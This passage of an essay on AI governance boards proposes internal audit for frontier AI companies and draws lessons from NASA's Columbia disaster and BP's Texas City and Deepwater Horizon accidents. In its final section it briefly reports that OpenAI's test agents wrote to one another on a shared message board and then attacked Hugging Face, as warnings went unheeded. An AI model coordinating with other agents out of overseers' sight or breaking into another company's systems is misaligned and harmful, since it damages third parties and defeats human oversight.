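Internal auditors, the last of the three lines, could check whether an AI governance board is doing its job. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose the same for companies that build the most advanced models.

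They describe three levels of audit. Model-level audits would check whether tests for dangerous capabilities are valid and whether the model's refusals withstand attacks. These audits are the most direct check, but they are expensive, can delay releases and go out of date quickly. System-level audits would cover access controls, monitoring and incident response. Governance-level audits would examine who makes decisions, how concerns escalate and who can override a safeguard. These are cheaper and stay useful for longer, because companies change their committees less often than their models.

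Governance-level audits suit the failures described here. For instance, an auditor who had traced a handful of OpenAI's alerts in June 2026 might have noticed that warnings about the agents' message board were not reaching incident response leaders.

The proposal has practical limits. Advanced developers release a major model about every 110 days, so an annual audit would happen only once every three releases. Few auditors understand these models, and giving outsiders access to technical secrets creates a security risk. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists. This does not help much if a powerful founder dominates the directors who receive the audit. Internal auditors also have no authority to stop a project, so the directors must act on the findings.

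The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers some reason to try this. Companies that sign it must assign responsibility for checking that their risk management is adequate, though they can choose who does the checking. They must also report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

### What separates a working board from a rubber stamp

An effective governance board learns about risky systems without relying on voluntary reports, has time to examine them, and can enforce its decisions. The evidence varies across these three requirements.

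| A working board | A rubber stamp | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Learns of systems from purchasing records and inventories as well as from project teams | Sees only what teams submit | Good evidence that systems go missing, from audits of the IRS and other agencies; little on the resulting harm |
| Sorts cases well and spends its time on the dangerous ones | Skims everything | FBI waiting times and queue theory; almost nothing on hours per case |
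| Changes, delays or refuses some projects, including valuable ones | Approves whatever arrives | A few refusals at IBM and Google Cloud, described by their own officials; no refusal rates |
| Can block a use, or make a named executive overrule it | Gives advice that nobody has to answer | Theory and practitioners' opinions; no comparison of boards with and without this power |
| Checks that teams keep to its conditions, and tells other units what went wrong | Closes the file on approval | GAO and the luxury group study show that sharing fails; no test of how much harm it would prevent |

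People probably argue most about a board's authority to stop projects, but that authority is useless if a dangerous project never reaches the board. For an organization that buys most of its AI, the cheapest improvement may be a rule that the purchasing department cannot pay for an AI system without a case number from the board.

Internal auditors could compare the original proposals for 20 approved projects with what staff now use. If review changed none of the projects, the auditors could test the board by submitting a proposal with a serious flaw.

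## Older evidence from NASA and BP

Outsiders rarely get to read the emails behind an AI governance board's decision to approve something harmful. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, killing its seven astronauts, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduced dozens of internal emails from NASA. Official inquiries also examined BP's internal workings after its Texas City refinery exploded in 2005 and its Deepwater Horizon well blew out in 2010. Both organizations then changed the powers of their safety staff, so each can be compared before and after the change.

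### Three requests for a photograph

During *Columbia*'s launch on January 16, 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Analysts saw the impact on film the next day. Military telescopes or satellites might have been able to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests for such pictures.

| Flight day | Request | Result |
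|---|---|---|
| 2 | The head of the group studying launch film asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center | Hale contacted the military on day 7 |
| 6 | A contractor's manager asked Lambert Austin, who ran shuttle systems integration | Austin phoned the military to find out what a request would involve |
| 6 | Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the team assessing the damage, emailed an engineering manager | The request went outside the mission's chain of command, and managers treated it as an engineer's wish |

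After Hale's call the military began to prepare. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for the pictures, and all said no. She did not ask the team assessing the damage, and later said she had not known it wanted pictures. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. According to notes from that day, Ham said that nothing could be done even if the pictures showed damage. Nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the pictures might be.

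NASA later concluded that it might have been able to rescue the crew by rushing another shuttle, *Atlantis*, to launch by February 10, five days before *Columbia* ran out of the canisters that cleaned its air. The board thought a rescue was conceivable if managers had been certain of the damage before day 7, so a picture ordered on the morning of day 7 would probably have come too late. The five-day delay between the first request and Hale's call may have done more harm than Ham's refusal.

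The warning also weakened as it passed up to managers. The engineers used a computer model to estimate the damage, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the debris the model was designed for. The model predicted holes deeper than the shuttle's protective tiles. The engineers judged that the model overestimated the damage, but they still wanted pictures. Their 40-minute briefing became a three-minute item at Ham's meeting, with little discussion of how uncertain the result was. Managers expected the engineers to prove that the wing was unsafe, but denied them the pictures that would have been the best evidence.

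### Safety staff on the program's payroll

NASA safety staff attended all the relevant meetings but were mostly silent. A manager from the headquarters safety office did raise the pictures with Bryan O'Connor, NASA's most senior safety official, who deferred to the shuttle's managers.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed the way NASA funded and organized safety work. The shuttle program bought safety services from NASA's field centers, so it decided how much checking it wanted and paid the people who did it. One official at Johnson Space Center held four roles across the center, the program and headquarters, and had to independently assess his own activities. The board concluded that safety staff could either rubber-stamp the program's analyses or argue in committees where "the other side almost always has more information and analytic capability".

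NASA's safety staff were less independent than an organization chart would have suggested. After the *Challenger* disaster in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority or control of funding. In 1990 GAO recommended central funding for safety staff, but NASA did not introduce it. By 2003 headquarters set safety policy and the programs decided how to carry it out, a federated arrangement like the Pentagon's for Responsible AI.

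The shuttle program could also waive its own safety requirements. It listed 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review.

### NASA's technical authority

The board recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority that would set technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Only the authority could grant waivers. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own funding and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff. The proposed authority would have had more control than the Pentagon's weapons testers, whose findings are only advisory. It would also have kept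 waivers away from anyone responsible for schedule, whereas an official responsible for fast delivery oversees them at the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board.

One of the board's models was the Navy's nuclear reactor program, which had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Another was the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks Air Force rockets before launch. The board gave a failure rate of 2.9 percent for launches with these checks and 14.6 percent for commercial launches. The comparison came from a briefing at a forum linked to the corporation itself. The checks may also have caused only part of the gap, because Air Force and commercial launches may have differed in other ways, such as how proven their rockets were.

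NASA first gave technical authority to individual experts called warrant holders, each responsible for a system, such as the shuttle's engines, or for a field of engineering. They answered to NASA's chief engineer, drew their funding from a headquarters pool, and had equal standing with program managers on human safety. After about a year, a new administrator, Michael Griffin, moved the authority into the engineering departments at NASA's centers. Engineers there report through the center's director, not the program manager, and can take a dispute up to the administrator. This put the authority closer to the work, but those departments also do much of the programs' engineering, so some engineers must judge the work of close colleagues.

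NASA has kept Griffin's version. Its *Technical Authority FAQs* describes three branches, for engineering, safety and health, and presents them as carrying out the board's recommendation. The *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan Decision Memo* (2018) records that senior officials decided to keep both the structure and its independent funding. NASA's governance directive still provided for technical authority in 2023.

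Later reviewers worried more about whether the arrangement had enough people and support. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, advises NASA and Congress. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*, the panel wrote in its 2025 report that technical authority needs adequate resources and sustained support from leaders, as well as independence from cost and schedule pressure. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that budget cuts will leave NASA with its smallest staff since 1960. The panel also warned that buying flights as a service from private companies makes it less clear who is accountable for safety.

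NASA's independent safety authority was tested in June 2024, when Boeing's Starliner spacecraft developed problems while carrying two astronauts to the International Space Station. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* (Clark, 2025) reports the panel's finding that NASA's own workforce was unsure how serious the problems were. Independent authority had not made the risk clear to everyone who needed to understand it. But NASA eventually sent Starliner back empty and brought the astronauts home in a SpaceX capsule. It chose caution without first requiring proof of danger, although having a second spacecraft made that choice much easier than it would have been in 2003.

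### BP's business units

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured about 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, found failings at every level of the company. At the board's urging, BP set up and paid for an independent panel under former secretary of state James Baker. The panel examined BP's five American refineries (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

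The Baker panel found that BP had treated declining injury rates as a sign that its refineries were under control, as Izundu reported in the *Oil & Gas Journal*. But those rates mostly reflect accidents such as falls and cuts, rather than process safety, which means keeping dangerous substances inside pipes and tanks. A refinery can reduce falls for years while an explosion becomes more likely. An AI company could make the same mistake if it took a decline in rude chatbot answers as evidence that its agents would not break into other companies' computers.

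Andrew Hopkins, the sociologist of industrial accidents, thought BP's decentralized structure was one reason it overlooked major risks. Safety concerns had to pass through managers with commercial priorities, who could discount them before they reached anyone more senior. A refinery manager, for example, could be responsible both for the refinery's profits and for deciding whether to pass a worrying report up.

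BP appointed a company-wide safety chief after Texas City, but at least one unit apparently moved its safety staff further from the top. According to a question in ProPublica's *The Questions BP Didn't Answer* (2010), BP's Alaska subsidiary put its safety oversight team in a lower tier of management and ended the team's direct line to the subsidiary's president soon after Tony Hayward became BP's chief executive in 2007. A reporter's unanswered question is weaker evidence than an inquiry's finding, but this one describes a specific change that BP could have denied.

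On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill. The Baker panel had examined refineries, not drilling, so the disaster does not show that its recommendations failed. BP's own investigators called for clearer standards, closer oversight of contractors and better follow-up when safety reviews found faults. The Belfer Center's *How BP Commission Dropped Ball* criticizes the presidential commission on the spill for not asking why BP's leaders had not taken such obvious steps earlier. The recommendation about follow-up suggests that some reviewers had found faults and nobody made the units fix them.

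### A safety division that could intervene

In September 2010 BP's incoming chief executive, Bob Dudley, announced a central Safety and Operational Risk division. According to EHS Today's *BP Creates New Safety and Risk Division* (2010), the division could intervene in all of BP's technical activities, and its head, Mark Bly, reported directly to Dudley. The division would also audit whether units followed common standards. Dittrick reported in *BP sets up safety division, restructures upstream* that it would place its own experts in refineries and exploration projects.

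A BP spokesman said Bly would be more powerful than earlier safety chiefs because his representatives in the business units could intervene when practices fell short (Claims Journal, 2010). For example, if an engineer doubted the cement sealing a well, more testing could cost the drilling unit a great deal of money each day. The unit's managers could previously decide that the cement was good enough, but under the new arrangement Bly's representative could intervene, and any objection from the unit would go up a reporting line that ended with the chief executive.

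These representatives worked beside the people they checked but reported elsewhere. This would give them much of an embedded reviewer's knowledge while making them less dependent on the unit's head. By contrast, Google moved its responsibility staff twice, and each move changed both where they worked and whom they reported to.

PropertyCasualty360 (2011) reported that the division was fully operational by June 2011. It is much harder to establish how often its staff stopped work after that, or how long they kept the power to do so. The accounts from 2010 and 2011 mostly repeat BP's description of the division's powers. BP also removed its head of exploration and reorganized that business, so a better safety record afterwards would have had several possible causes. A list of the division's interventions, including any that a unit resisted, would show whether the representatives had real authority.

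### Does structure create culture?

Companies often respond to accidents with campaigns to improve their "safety culture". Hopkins, in *Organising for Safety* (2019), argues that these campaigns seldom work because they ignore the main source of culture, organizational structure. SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Hopkins challenges safety culture advocates to look at structure* (2019) calls the book a radical departure from his earlier writing on culture.

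Hopkins argues that refinery workers learn how much safety matters from what happens when a safety specialist asks to shut down a unit, not just from posters. If the specialist reports to a manager with production targets and usually loses, workers learn that production comes first. They start to expect that a serious concern will stop work when the specialist can appeal to someone outside the unit and sometimes wins. Hopkins told Safety Solutions that companies need a chief risk officer who reports to the chief executive and has the power to set "the way we do things around here". In *Why 'safety cultures' don't work*, he adds that leaders must identify the warning signs of catastrophe and eliminate them, instead of trying to change attitudes on the front line.

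The Columbia board gave culture more independent weight, describing it as a force that can "persist through reorganizations and the reassignment of key personnel". Its history of NASA supports that. The agency created a headquarters safety office in 1986, but by 2003 its managers were again treating repeated damage as normal. Hopkins could reply that NASA had changed its organization chart without changing who paid the safety staff or who made the decisions. That reply is persuasive for NASA, but if every failed reorganization counts as incomplete, no failure can count against the theory.

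Accident inquiries also leave out the decentralized organizations that avoided disaster, and those into *Columbia* and Texas City shared some experts. Nancy Leveson and Douglas Wiegmann contributed to a forum on safety programs for the *Columbia* board and later sat on the Baker panel. Frank Bowman, who had run the Navy reactor program that the board admired, also sat on the panel. Both inquiries blamed the organization more than individuals, but although they examined different evidence, they did not reach that conclusion quite independently.

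Even so, Hopkins's points about money and reporting lines are well supported. The Columbia board showed who paid the safety staff, which meetings they attended and how little they said. The claim that a strong central safety function will change everyone else's behavior needs evidence from the years after a reform, which BP's announcements do not provide.

### Decisions near the problem

Research on high-reliability organizations seems to support the opposite conclusion. These organizations, such as nuclear submarine fleets, run dangerous technology with very few serious accidents. According to this research, decisions in a crisis should move to the people who know most about the problem, whatever their rank. On an aircraft carrier, for instance, a junior sailor who sees something on the deck can halt a landing without waiting for an officer.

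The Columbia board drew on this research and called the ability to switch between centralized and decentralized ways of working "the hallmark of a high-reliability organization". The board thought the shuttle program could not manage both at once. Mission Control was very good at solving unexpected problems locally, but the engineers studying the foam had a vague mandate and little direct contact with the managers in charge.

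Those engineers needed the right to order a photograph, but not necessarily the right to make the final decision. They did not have the right model, they explained away its alarming result, and on January 24 they reported that the strike did not endanger the flight. The right to order a photograph does little harm when the engineers are wrong, and it could have corrected their mistake as well as their managers'. People closest to a problem can also misread it, as staff on the Deepwater Horizon did when they misinterpreted a pressure test on the evening of the blowout.

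Hopkins and the high-reliability researchers disagree less if we separate the kinds of decision. An independent central body can set standards and grant exceptions, which can usually wait a few days, while people on the spot can stop work or gather more information when there is no time to wait. The hard case is when a local expert wants to continue against a central rule. Obeying the rule may be dangerous if it is wrong for the emergency, but a unit under commercial pressure will also have a reason to claim emergencies. Requiring the expert to record the exception and defend it to the central body afterwards would at least make abuse easier to spot.

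Adding reviewers does not always improve safety either. The board also used normal accident theory, which holds that complex systems will sometimes fail in ways nobody expects. Each additional safeguard makes the system more complex and can create new ways for it to fail.

### How well the comparison fits AI

After the *Columbia* accident, the investigation board tested how well the shuttle's wing panels withstood foam strikes. NASA's own safety staff could have done this years earlier if they had had more authority. No similar test can establish the cause if a lonely person becomes more withdrawn after months of talking to a chatbot. But AI companies have better records of some events than NASA did. METR could read what OpenAI's agents wrote to one another before they attacked Hugging Face, whereas nobody could inspect *Columbia*'s wing after launch without a photograph or a spacewalk.

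NASA and BP also understood their hazards better than AI developers do. The shuttle's designers had required that no debris hit it, and oil companies have long known that escaping vapor can explode. AI developers have no equally settled list of dangerous behavior, so an independent authority would have to write many of its standards before it could enforce them. But familiarity made the foam seem safer than it was. It had struck shuttles for 22 years without destroying one, and managers came to treat it as a maintenance problem. OpenAI's on-call staff had much less time to get used to agents sharing a message board, but they also decided the test could continue.

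Disasters are also too rare to show whether a reform worked. The shuttle flew 113 missions through *Columbia*'s last flight, and two ended in disaster, a rate of 1.8 percent. It then flew 22 more without a disaster. If the reforms had achieved nothing and the risk had stayed at 1.8 percent, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about two in three. NASA had also changed the tank's foam and begun inspecting shuttles in orbit, so even a much longer safe run would not have proved that independent technical authority helped.

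Companies that release AI products every week could learn faster from smaller events. They could track how many days pass between a tester's first request for more evidence and an answer, and how often the evidence changes the decision. At NASA, there were three requests for more evidence during *Columbia*'s last flight.
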